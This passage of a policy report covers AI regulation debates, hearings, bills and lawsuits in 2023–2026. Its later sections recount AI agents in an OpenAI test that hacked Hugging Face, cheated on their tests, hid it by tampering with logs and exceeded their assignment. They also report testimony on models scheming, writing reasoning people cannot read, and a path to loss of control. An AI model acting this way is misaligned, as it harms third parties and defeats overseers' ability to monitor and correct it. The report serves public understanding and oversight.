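The Senate did hear about those workers on July 25, when Hawley put a *Wall Street Journal* article into the record. According to the article, the Kenyan contractors received between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour on average and said the material had traumatized them. Hawley called this "old-fashioned" exploitation and asked how common it was in the industry. One of the critics' main examples therefore came up at a hearing that also discussed extinction, but no workers or critics were there to describe it. Of the six witnesses at the two hearings, three came from AI companies and three were professors. The two professors who testified in July were best known in Washington for their warnings about loss of control.

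### Whom the warnings served

Critics also suspected that companies stood to gain from warning that AI might threaten humanity. Such a warning is also advertising, like Amodei's forecast about office jobs. If Congress responds by requiring licenses, a large company can afford lawyers and testing that a start-up may not be able to. And legislators who are planning for future models may put off rules on copyright, pay or discrimination that would cost the company money now.

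Senator Richard Durbin said in May that he could not recall large companies coming to "plead with us to regulate them." Marcus warned of regulatory capture, in which an agency ends up serving the companies it should be overseeing, and said it might lead to rules that only kept out small competitors. Hawley said that agencies "usually get captured" and asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Marcus replied that litigation could take a decade or more.

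Altman's proposal doesn't entirely fit the accusation. He said regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and that Congress should leave room for start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects. A rule that exempts small companies only while their models remain weak can still protect the leaders from companies trying to catch up. But Marcus, Bengio and Russell, none of whom ran a leading laboratory, also supported licensing.

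IBM's testimony also complicates the argument, because a company can use present harms as easily as extinction to argue for the regulation it prefers. Montgomery opposed a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. When a senator asked what could go wrong with an agency, she cited the risk of failing to hold companies accountable for "the harms that they're causing today." That sounds like the critics' position, but it probably also suited IBM, because rules about uses place much of the burden on the bank or employer that deploys a system, whereas a license places it on the developer.

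OpenAI's conduct gives the critics some support. In June 2023 *Time* reported that the company had lobbied European officials the year before to keep its general-purpose systems out of the "high-risk" category of the EU's AI Act, which carries heavy obligations. By 2025 Altman and other executives were urging senators to take a hands-off approach, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript Sam Altman Testifies at US Senate Hearing on AI Competitiveness*. In 2026 OpenAI's lawyers dismissed Russell as a "doomer."

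This is good evidence that OpenAI's enthusiasm for regulation depended on the rules and the political mood. It is weaker evidence that the company used fear of extinction to obtain licensing, since it stopped pressing for strict regulation before Congress passed any such law. Altman also wrote his sentence about the end of humanity before OpenAI existed. A company's motives for giving a warning do not determine whether the warning is correct.

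### Whether the same safeguards serve both ends

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, answered the critics on the day the extinction statement appeared. He wrote that societies can manage several risks at once and that the choice was "not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" One way to defend this view is to show that a single safeguard can address both near-term harms and existential risk.

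The July witnesses suggested several measures. Russell wanted the government to force companies to withdraw systems that break rules, whether by defaming a real person or by helping terrorists build biological weapons. All three witnesses agreed that companies should report serious incidents, as airlines do. Amodei called mandatory testing a "scaffolding" that could begin with one danger and later cover many. He also thought long-term risks were too abstract to address directly through policy, and that it might be best to approach them through nearer-term risks that "serve as practice."

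His written statement, however, shows where the two aims compete. He wanted tests for biological, cyber and radiological misuse to have "top priority," and said the tests "could also cover" bias, misinformation and child safety. Suppose an agency has twenty testers, checking each model for weapons risks takes all of them a month, and companies release a new model every month. The agency will have no testers free to check for bias, even though the law tells it to do both.

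Some safeguards help with only one problem. Derek Mobley would get no benefit from a kill switch, for example, and a minimum wage for content moderators would not help control a system that resists shutdown. The "yes/and" argument works best for general tools such as liability, outside audits and incident reports. It works less well for budgets and staff, which were the critics' concern.

### What the survey experiments found

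One part of the claim that extinction talk distracts people is easy to test. It is that people who hear about extinction become less worried about present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (*PNAS*, 2025).

The researchers ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described immediate effects such as bias, or described AI's benefits. The researchers then asked them how concerned they were about various risks.

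Participants who had read headlines about catastrophe became more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms, which suggests that concern about one does not reduce concern about the other. In general, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones.

This is strong evidence against one version of the distraction claim, but weaker evidence against the version that matters to a legislature, which concerns limited time and money. A survey respondent can rate both dangers as very serious, but a committee chair with one free afternoon has to choose a subject, and a foundation with $10 million cannot give all of it to each of two projects. Participants also read headlines that the researchers had selected, so the experiments could not show whether newspapers run fewer stories about bias when they run more about extinction. The experiments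 also did not measure the effects of months of such coverage.

Matthew Sisco and colleagues (2023) used surveys, social media posts and news coverage to examine whether the COVID-19 pandemic had displaced worry about climate change or attention to it. People who worried more about the pandemic did not worry less about the climate, but as attention to the pandemic rose, attention to climate change fell. If the same pattern holds for AI, Hoes and Gilardi could be right about what people fear while the critics are right about what gets discussed. The comparison is imperfect because the pandemic disrupted daily life, and a warning about future AI does not.

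Erich Grunewald, an AI policy researcher, looked for displacement more directly in a December 2023 essay. He examined new policies, internet searches, the online followings of people who campaign on present harms, and donations to their organizations. He found little sign that any of these had suffered from the attention to existential risk. But interest in AI generally was growing rapidly that year, so present harms might have received even more attention without the talk of extinction.

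### What distraction would look like in a legislature

A count of hearings is not enough to show that talk of extinction distracted legislators from present harms. Suppose a legislature held two hearings on AI in 2022, both about discrimination, and ten in 2023, six about present harms and four about catastrophe. The share devoted to present harms fell from 100 to 60 percent, but the number of hearings on them tripled. To show distraction, someone would have to establish that there would have been more than six if nobody had mentioned extinction. Fear of extinction might even have attracted legislators who then became interested in hiring software.

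The Senate's 2023 calendar gives the distraction claim only modest support. Majority leader Chuck Schumer organized nine private forums on AI that autumn. Russell contributed *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) to one titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios." Others covered the workforce, elections, privacy and liability, and copyright.

Legislation is better evidence of legislators' priorities than talk, because a bill takes up staff time and political favors. In May 2025 President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them. By early December 2026, Congress had still passed no law to license frontier AI or control its catastrophic risks. California passed Senate Bill 53, on catastrophic risk, and Senate Bill 243, on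 companion chatbots, within weeks of each other in 2025. Colorado postponed its law against algorithmic discrimination because businesses objected, not because legislators were preoccupied with extinction.

None of this rules out distraction in a particular committee. It would be convincing evidence if a chair cancelled a planned hearing on hiring bias to make room for one on rogue AI, or if a sponsor gave up worker protections to win votes for a frontier AI bill. Budgets could also show distraction, if an agency moved money from discrimination cases to testing for loss of control. Journalists have found less direct evidence. *Politico* reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that spends heavily on catastrophic risk, was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices. Those fellows could influence what legislators worked on, but the report could not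 show which subjects they had displaced.

Researchers could also run an experiment on legislators. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff have already emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy, randomly varying whether the message contained a story or expert information, and measured how many engaged with it. A similar study could send some offices a briefing on extinction and others a neutral one, then let each office choose one meeting with an expert, on either hiring discrimination or loss of control. Unlike the people in the survey experiments, the legislators would have to give up one subject to hear about the other.

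## The 2026 hearings on rogue AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. (An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, with little human direction.) The break-in gave witnesses at later hearings a small-scale example of losing control of AI. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had no such case to cite when they warned senators about that risk in 2023. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing about attacks by AI agents on September 30, and the New York City Council held one on the risks of AI on October 5.

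### The break-in

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, detected the intrusion itself, largely with its own AI tools. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an attack that an autonomous agent system carried out from start to finish. The company reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, and five days later OpenAI announced that its models were, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports that the hacking took place between July 9 and 13 and involved more than 17,600 separate actions.

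The Senate hearing made it clearer how many agents were involved. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents to test their cybersecurity skills. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. Some earlier coverage mentioned only two agents, apparently meaning the two models the agents ran on, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype.

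The confirmed damage was fairly small. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents reached five customer datasets, a database, internal credentials and some of the company's source code. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models on its site, which many other companies build on. Fortune (2026) reported that Modal Labs, another technology company, said an OpenAI agent had also gained access to its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm.

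The July incident offered some evidence for all three conditions that Bengio and his colleagues list for loss of control. The agents did things OpenAI had not asked for, tried to hide them, and could reach other companies' systems from inside a test.

However, people stopped the agents within days, so the incident was not a full loss of control. About 93 percent of the agents took no part in the break-in, though some of them may never have come across the message board.

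Even so, a past event gives a witness evidence that a forecast cannot. In 2023 a skeptical senator could answer Bengio's timelines only with a different estimate, but an intrusion leaves logs that investigators from several organizations can read and argue about. In court, a Hugging Face engineer could testify about those logs as a fact witness, without giving an opinion on the future of AI.

### Four of the Senate witnesses

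The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) is the official page for the September 30 hearing, which Josh Hawley chaired. The five witnesses testified under oath. Hawley said he had also invited Sam Altman, who declined. OpenAI said the invitation arrived the Friday before the Wednesday hearing.

Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had the most to report about the incident. OpenAI had brought in METR to assess how the agents behaved. Painter told senators that the agents had found ways to cheat on their tests, then spent days trying to conceal it, including by interfering with logs. Logs can provide evidence of that behavior, but his statement that hacking Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of a "much more ambitious goal" is an inference about the agents' purpose. Someone could reply that software trained to score well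 will exploit any route to a high score, without anything like a plan.

Painter's other main point was about supervision. Agents now finish tasks that would take human experts days, and they work so fast and in such numbers that people often can't check their work in detail. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that companies therefore use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Painter asked companies and the government to publish more about incidents and about how well safeguards work. These points concern the present and would be useful even to senators who think extinction is fantasy.

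Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people. He reported that researchers already see "scheming," in which a model knowingly misleads people while pursuing some other goal. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far AI systems were from communicating in ways people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. A year earlier, researchers studying an OpenAI model had found reasoning that was only partly in English and that they could not fully understand. Developers look for signs of misbehavior in a model's "chain of thought," the text it writes while working through a problem, so they would lose one of their main tools if that text became unreadable.

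Hobbhahn inferred from such findings that AI's capabilities are growing faster than researchers' ability to monitor it. He also forecast that leading companies could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years. His description of the recent incidents as "warning shots" was partly a forecast too, because the term implies that something worse will follow. He recommended independent testing throughout a model's development, including while companies use it only internally.

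Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems from hackers, described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system guided the attacker toward the network that runs the utility's equipment and tried thousands of times to log in. The login attempts failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette concluded that AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry," though not necessarily inventing new kinds of attack on industrial systems.

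The Monterrey case differs from the Hugging Face incident because a person chose the target and the AI helped, which makes it an example of misuse rather than loss of control. An ordinary precaution stopped the attack. Gaudette worried that many small American utilities lack the staff and money for such precautions. Congress could address that shortage without taking a position on what AI will be able to do in 2028.

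Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, said that state injury law and the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices could already support civil cases against AI companies, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Criminal cases are harder, because hacking statutes usually require proof of intent and their drafters had human hackers in mind. He wanted Congress to adopt strict liability when an AI agent causes physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. His only forecast was that without new legislation the courts would produce "a lot of confusing case law." A trial judge would probably not have let a jury hear most of this, because judges, not experts, tell juries what the law is.

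### Kokotajlo's path to disaster

Daniel Kokotajlo made the longest argument. His job at OpenAI had included forecasting the future of AI, and he resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, gives the text of his five-minute statement. Its steps, slightly rearranged, are these:

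| Step | What he offered in support |
|---|---|
| AI systems sometimes pursue goals they were not given, and hide it | The Hugging Face incident |
| Companies will automate AI research itself | AI already writes almost all their code; his own guess of a 50 percent chance by the end of 2028 |
| People will rely on AI to tell them what far larger groups of agents are doing | An OpenAI researcher's description of his own work |
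| Dangerous behavior will become harder to notice | Models recognize tests, their reasoning is harder to read, and they are getting better at hacking |
| AI systems with the wrong goals will build their successors, which will enter the economy and the military, with disastrous results | An appeal to the earlier steps |

The first step has the best support, since Painter and Hobbhahn described similar behavior. Kokotajlo said the agents "knew" they were exceeding their assignment, which is a reasonable reading because the agents tried to hide what they had done.

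The second step combines an observation with a guess. Other insiders also say that AI writes most of the code at these companies. But research involves more than coding, and Kokotajlo said only that companies were starting to train AI to do the rest. He presented the 50 percent as a personal guess, and anyone can check the forecast when 2028 ends. Hobbhahn's estimate of two years is similar, but the two men work in the same small field and draw on much the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker support for the forecast than it seems.

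For the third step he quoted Dan Selsam, a prominent OpenAI researcher who had written that he barely looked at raw code anymore. In court, the quotation could have drawn the same hearsay objection as the probabilities Russell borrowed for his report, but the Senate added it to the record. It is good evidence of how Selsam works but weaker evidence of how the whole industry does.

The Hugging Face incident supports the fourth step more than one might expect. Kokotajlo said that the agents had scored reasonably well on tests of whether they would behave as intended, so the tests had not revealed the problem. But Hugging Face found the attack within days, although it was the victim and not the company running the agents.

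The last step has the least support. In July the agents tried to cheat on a test and took some data and credentials. For this to lead to disaster, AI systems would need goals that are dangerous on a large scale and persist across generations of models, and people would have to fail to correct them in time. In his statement, Kokotajlo does not argue separately for any of these conditions. He called putting "AIs in charge of making the AIs that make the AIs" a "recipe for disaster", but he did not use the word "extinction" or say what the disaster would be or how likely it was.

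A senator could accept everything Kokotajlo said about 2026 and reasonably remain unsure about the ending. The five-minute limit explains part of the gap in his argument, and the danger could still be serious even if the last step is weak.

Kokotajlo recommended greater transparency and said the government should make companies redirect computing power away from AI research. On transparency, he said OpenAI had experienced several episodes of rogue agents but let METR investigate only one, with six days on site. He compared this to asking someone to investigate a death at Jurassic Park while forbidding questions about the other escaped dinosaurs. On computing power, he cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs for AI research. Reducing that share to 10 percent would cut the computing power for research by four fifths and leave more for customers and safety work.

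### Hawley asks who pays

Earlier that month, Hawley had seemed receptive to talk of extinction. In a letter to Altman announcing an investigation of the incident, he wrote that "more AI experts are warning about the existential risks of AI," Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. But at the hearing, MeriTalk reports, he said he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence and objected to "all of this talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us."

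Hawley was partly responding to the AI companies. Several AI executives had warned of an existential threat and asked for regulation, but Hawley said they also wanted to help write the rules and to be exempt from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. He answered these proposals with "no, no, no." The companies argue that they might need an exemption to slow down together, but to Hawley it looked like permission to collude.

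He proposed treating AI agents as products instead. He said a company that recklessly builds an agent that crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank should pay: "If you break it, you pay for it." He predicted that companies would take more care if they knew they would be liable. Senators can support this proposal without agreeing on the probability of extinction.

Liability can also reduce larger dangers if they have the same causes as smaller ones. A company that improves its monitoring to avoid being sued over a hacked bank may also catch something worse. But the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent to a disaster that could cost more than the company is worth, or to human extinction, which would leave nobody to collect damages.

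In early October, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. The bill builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. As MeriTalk describes it, the bill sets separate rules for operators, who run agents, and developers, who build them. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask courts to block hacking by operators and developers.

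The bill is milder than Hawley's slogan, "If you break it, you pay for it," which describes strict liability. Ohm had recommended strict liability for the worst cases. Under the bill, a developer that took reasonable precautions would not have to pay for harm its agent caused. But the bill would help prosecutors with the problem of intent that Ohm had raised, since they would not have to prove that a developer wanted anyone hacked.

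OpenAI was both the developer and the operator of the agents in July. It was testing whether they could hack, so it could hardly have denied knowing that they might be able to, and a case under such a law would depend mainly on its safeguards. But a new criminal law could not apply to what happened in July. The day before the hearing, an advocacy group had sued OpenAI over the incident under California law.

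The bill covers only hacking, so it would not help Derek Mobley or Adam Raine's parents. But it addresses a danger that has already caused damage and that, if Kokotajlo is right, might be an early form of a much larger one.

### The New York City Council

The New York hearing was larger and less orderly. For the first time since 2022, the council met as a Committee of the Whole, with all 51 members, to consider ten bills on AI. Speaker Julie Menin wanted the companies to answer in person. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, reports that OpenAI sent Morgan Dwyer, Anthropic sent Logan Graham, Google sent Alice Friend and Meta sent Shane Cahill. Elon Musk had told a jury in April that AI could kill everyone, but his company SpaceXAI sent nobody despite a subpoena. Stan (2026), in *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'*, reports that Menin planned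 to take the matter to court.

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, testified voluntarily. He had resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. He told the council that on the current path it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs," and that this "could end in human extinction." *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) has the fullest account of his testimony.

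Coxon put the probability of loss of control above 50 percent, but said only that extinction could follow. Someone who gives loss of control a 60 percent chance might still think extinction much less likely. "More likely than not" is also the standard of proof in a civil trial, but Coxon was only stating his own belief.

His firsthand observations are more useful as evidence. He said he had spent the end of his time at Anthropic trying to "automate" himself, and that AI now writes most of the code at these companies while "people do not check it that carefully anymore." This testimony from a former employee of a second company supports the second and third steps of Kokotajlo's argument.

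Alex Turner, a former safety researcher at Google DeepMind, appeared remotely under subpoena. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three" and warned that the country was racing to build "our own adversary here at home." His firsthand testimony was about his attempt to stop Google from signing a Pentagon contract that, he said, had no restrictions against killer robots or mass spying. He sent the head of Google DeepMind 25 pages of proposed terms and oversight measures, and Google signed while two senior policy executives still had them. A council member could check this account against emails, but not his estimate of the chance of a takeover.

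Kokotajlo, also under subpoena, repeated much of what he had told the Senate and added that OpenAI had needed days to find out what its agents were doing.

### OpenAI's answer about the number

Menin asked the company representatives how they would quantify the risk in the worst case. None of them gave a figure. Dugan reports that Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, answered, "I don't know," and said, "I also don't think it matters whether it's 1% or 10% or 20%," because none of those levels would be remotely acceptable. According to The Indian Express, she also said companies shouldn't train models without "an extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control.

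The exact risk matters less if the response is to stop, just as engineers should close a bridge today whether its chance of collapsing tomorrow is 1 or 20 percent. But OpenAI continues to train more capable models, so it must believe either that the risk from each new model is far below 1 percent or that it can accept a level Dwyer called unacceptable. Its estimate of the risk would help show which. An "extremely strong case" for control also implies a very small chance of failure, so a company that says it does not know the chance has not shown that it has made such a case.

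In her answer, Dwyer treated even a 1 percent chance of catastrophe as unacceptable, which is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's dismissal of Russell's views as "alarmist" before the Musk trial.

Menin also asked about an interview in which Altman had said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. Dwyer answered that some risks were clearly unacceptable, but that it was important to get the technology to as many people as possible. She did not say who should decide which bad things are worth accepting.

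### Jobs and bias in a ten-hour hearing

The three former researchers dominated the news coverage but were a small part of the hearing. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* lists 106 speakers over ten hours and eight minutes. Gioino's article appeared at 3:55 p.m., when about five hours of the hearing remained, so early reports like this are a poor guide to how much time each kind of harm received. BetaNYC has published a timestamp for each of the 830 turns, so a researcher could sort them by topic (jobs, bias, children, hacking and extinction) and add up the minutes. That count would be a better test of the distraction argument than most of the evidence from 2023.

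WNY Labor Today's *As Artificial Intelligence 'Threatens' Workers, Union Leaders & Whistleblowers Testify* (2026) reports that workers' representatives spoke at the hearing. World Journal's *AI衝擊紐約就業安全 初級白領職缺大減 市議會傳科技巨頭作證* cites a business group's findings, which circulated before the hearing, that entry-level vacancies in New York had fallen since ChatGPT's release by 40.6 percent in design, media and writing, 34.4 percent in customer service and 30.5 percent in clerical work. Entry-level vacancies that asked for AI skills had risen 55 percent.

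These numbers are harder to interpret than those in the Stanford payroll study. They count vacancies rather than employed people, and they start in late 2022, soon after job advertisements in exposed occupations had peaked. Without a comparison to jobs that AI can't do, they don't show how much of the fall AI caused. The city's economic development agency also forecast that AI could replace people in about 244,000 jobs.

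Before the hearing, council member Gale Brewer also said that "algorithms can discriminate" and asked how the city's own office for overseeing them was working, according to CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony*. City lawmakers were considering limits on AI in public schools. At the Senate hearing, Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, had also asked about AI-powered fraud and harm to children.

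One of the council's bills deals with both kinds of danger. Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat* describes a proposal to ban the sale or use of certain AI models in the city unless an outside body has checked them for performance, privacy, safety and disparate impact. A human operator would also have to be able to shut the models down. Violations could cost up to $25,000 each. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that societies could address present and future risks together, and this bill is a direct example of that approach.

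The bill's outside check for disparate impact could help someone like Mobley, who has spent years trying to get such data. Its shutdown rule probably would not have applied to the July attack, because the bill covers models that companies market, sell or deploy in New York City, and the attack came out of an internal OpenAI test, partly of an unreleased model.

Other bills would let people sue companies that failed to guard against foreseeable misuse, and would protect workers who report AI dangers. Someone whose complaint led the city to recover money could receive a quarter of it.

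### Those who doubt the warnings

According to The Indian Express's summary, President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both dismissed the warnings that autumn as trivial or a "hoax." Nvidia sells chips used to train AI models, so a slowdown would cost it money, although that doesn't mean Huang is wrong.

The Republicans who disagreed with Hawley at the Senate hearing mostly did not deny the danger. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears but objected to slowing down alone, saying, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gallego questioned that premise, asking why a government that restricts the internet and social media so severely would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. He had a point about China's interest in control, but it is less clear that the Chinese government would notice a problem in time, since OpenAI apparently did not.

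Another doubt concerns the word "rogue." Dubach argues that the July incident involved an agent system and not only a model. People chose the agents' tools, permissions and network connections and decided how to monitor them. On this view, OpenAI ran a dangerous test with weak containment, and the term "rogue AI" makes an engineering failure sound like a rebellion. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors had made a similar complaint about the 2023 pause letter.

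The argument explains how the agents got out better than why they hid their actions. Weak permissions don't make software tamper with logs, but training that rewards high scores might, and people design that training too. Hawley's bill fits this reading well because it holds the company responsible regardless of the agents' goals.

Now that rogue agents are known to exist, people may blame them for unrelated failures. In November Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds warned the White House that AI-enabled attacks were outpacing the country's defenses, and listed rogue AI disrupting banking services among recent incidents (*US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026)). A day earlier, the top homeland security official had said that aging computer systems, not cyberattacks, caused a series of recent technology outages, including some at banks.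 The two statements may refer to different events, but a future witness who cites an outage as evidence of rogue AI will need to show what caused it.

### The federal bills in December

The White House preferred voluntary commitments. On September 29, AI executives signed a set of safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding." At the next day's hearing, Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could simply stop being morally bound. IAPP reported that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Senate majority leader John Thune had been negotiating an AI safety bill that month, and that people involved thought it was the only realistic chance of passing one before the November elections. Congress did not pass such a law before the elections.

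Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published in December, compares three larger proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Other bills are narrower. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act after the Hugging Face incident. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, it would let the Department of Homeland Security step in when a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend. An older bill from Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced AI.

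| Proposal | What distinguishes it | Danger it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before an advanced model's release | Catastrophic risk |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies; makes developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties; allows limits on how fast capabilities grow | Loss of control, and the damage from smaller incidents |
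| AI Kill Switch Act | Lets officials order a company to shut down a model | Loss of control |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Makes developers and operators liable for hacking by agents | Near-term harm |
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | Evaluates risks from loss of control to damage to civil liberties and labor markets | Both kinds |

Approval before release, the main feature of the MONITOR Act, would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face incident, which happened during a company's own testing. Evaluators inside the company might have noticed the message board, and the SAFE AI Act's liability rule would have given Hugging Face a claim. That draft also comes closest to what Kokotajlo asked for, since its limit on the growth of capabilities could slow the automation of AI research. But most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress had passed it on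 the day of the Senate hearing, they would begin in spring 2028, nine months before the date by which Kokotajlo gives even odds that AI research will be automated.

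## Lawsuits that ask courts to stop frontier AI development

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026. By then, Florida, eight other states and five nonprofits had asked state judges to restrain the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Some wanted development to stop altogether. As far as is publicly known, no judge had granted any of the orders they requested.

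### Florida's consumer lawsuit

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026, in a state court in Highlands County. His *Complaint* (2026) contains ten claims, including four under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The others include negligence, defective design, failure to warn, and public nuisance (unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as health or safety). Uthmeier blamed ChatGPT for suicides, for helping mass shooters, and for addiction and cognitive decline among teenagers. He asked for damages, penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, and a permanent ban on the illegal practices, but did not expressly ask the court to halt development.

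In the defective design claim, Uthmeier argued that ChatGPT's risks outweigh its benefits, and he counted human extinction among the risks because OpenAI's own leaders had warned of it. In the next paragraph he cited self-harm and violence, which he called more immediate dangers and said had led to several deaths in Florida. The extinction argument is weak under product liability law because Altman's warnings were about future systems, not the chatbot Floridians were using, but a jury could ignore it and still find ChatGPT defective.

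OpenAI moved Florida's lawsuit to federal court because the complaint cited a federal law on children's privacy. The state objected that it had sued only under Florida law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that a federal judge sent the case back to state court in September.

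On September 28 Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction that would last until trial and, this time, stop OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and outside approval. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he also asked the court to make OpenAI keep minors off ChatGPT, warn users of its risks at every login, and stop the chatbot from using first-person language. He supported the motion with research on teenagers and a long list of incidents involving OpenAI's agents. In June, one agent entered an Australian government website containing private health information, and OpenAI did not tell the government until September.

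As evidence, Uthmeier quoted Mitch Prinstein's Senate testimony that children who form attachments to AI may develop "deep confusion about sentience and emotion." In court, OpenAI could object to the quotation as hearsay unless Florida called Prinstein as a witness. Uthmeier also cited research linking heavier ChatGPT use to loneliness in teenagers, but the best-known experiment to link heavier use to loneliness, by MIT and OpenAI, enrolled only adults.

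A party seeking a temporary injunction normally has to prove that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. Uthmeier argued that Florida is exempt from this requirement because the state's consumer law expressly authorizes injunctions, and that it only has to show a substantial likelihood of winning. If he is right, Florida does not have to argue about how soon a disaster might come. But it would still need to connect the order to the violation. Proof that OpenAI misled parents would justify an order about advertising much more easily than an order about training new models.

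Florida's attorney general also used Altman's public calls for a slowdown. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," he wrote, as quoted in WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). He called the requested order a rare injunction that the defendants had "publicly endorsed," according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. That overstates their support, because an executive who wants a slowdown that binds every company may not want one that binds only their own.

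OpenAI replied that it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company," and that it had already paused training of its most capable models. The pause could help OpenAI argue that no order is necessary, but courts are wary of defendants who stop voluntarily after being accused and remain free to start again. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

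### The suit over the Hugging Face break-in

The day after Florida filed its motion, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the break-in at Hugging Face. Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face, which had indicated that it would not sue. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, then decided it was important that "somebody do it," according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

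LASST accuses OpenAI of violating the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, California's anti-hacking law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes LASST's allegation that OpenAI knowingly entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, or caused the entry. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that LASST also alleges that OpenAI disabled the safeguards that restrict hacking during its tests and then failed to supervise the agents carefully.

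The anti-hacking law lets the owner of a hacked computer sue, but LASST says that, to its knowledge, nobody has hacked it this way. It therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The ban on "unlawful" practices lets a plaintiff sue over a violation of another law, even one that gives the plaintiff no right to sue. The plaintiff can ask for an injunction or for money back, but not for damages.

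Since January 1, 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm." This rules out a defense OpenAI might want to raise, that the agents acted on their own. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes LASST as saying, "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents."

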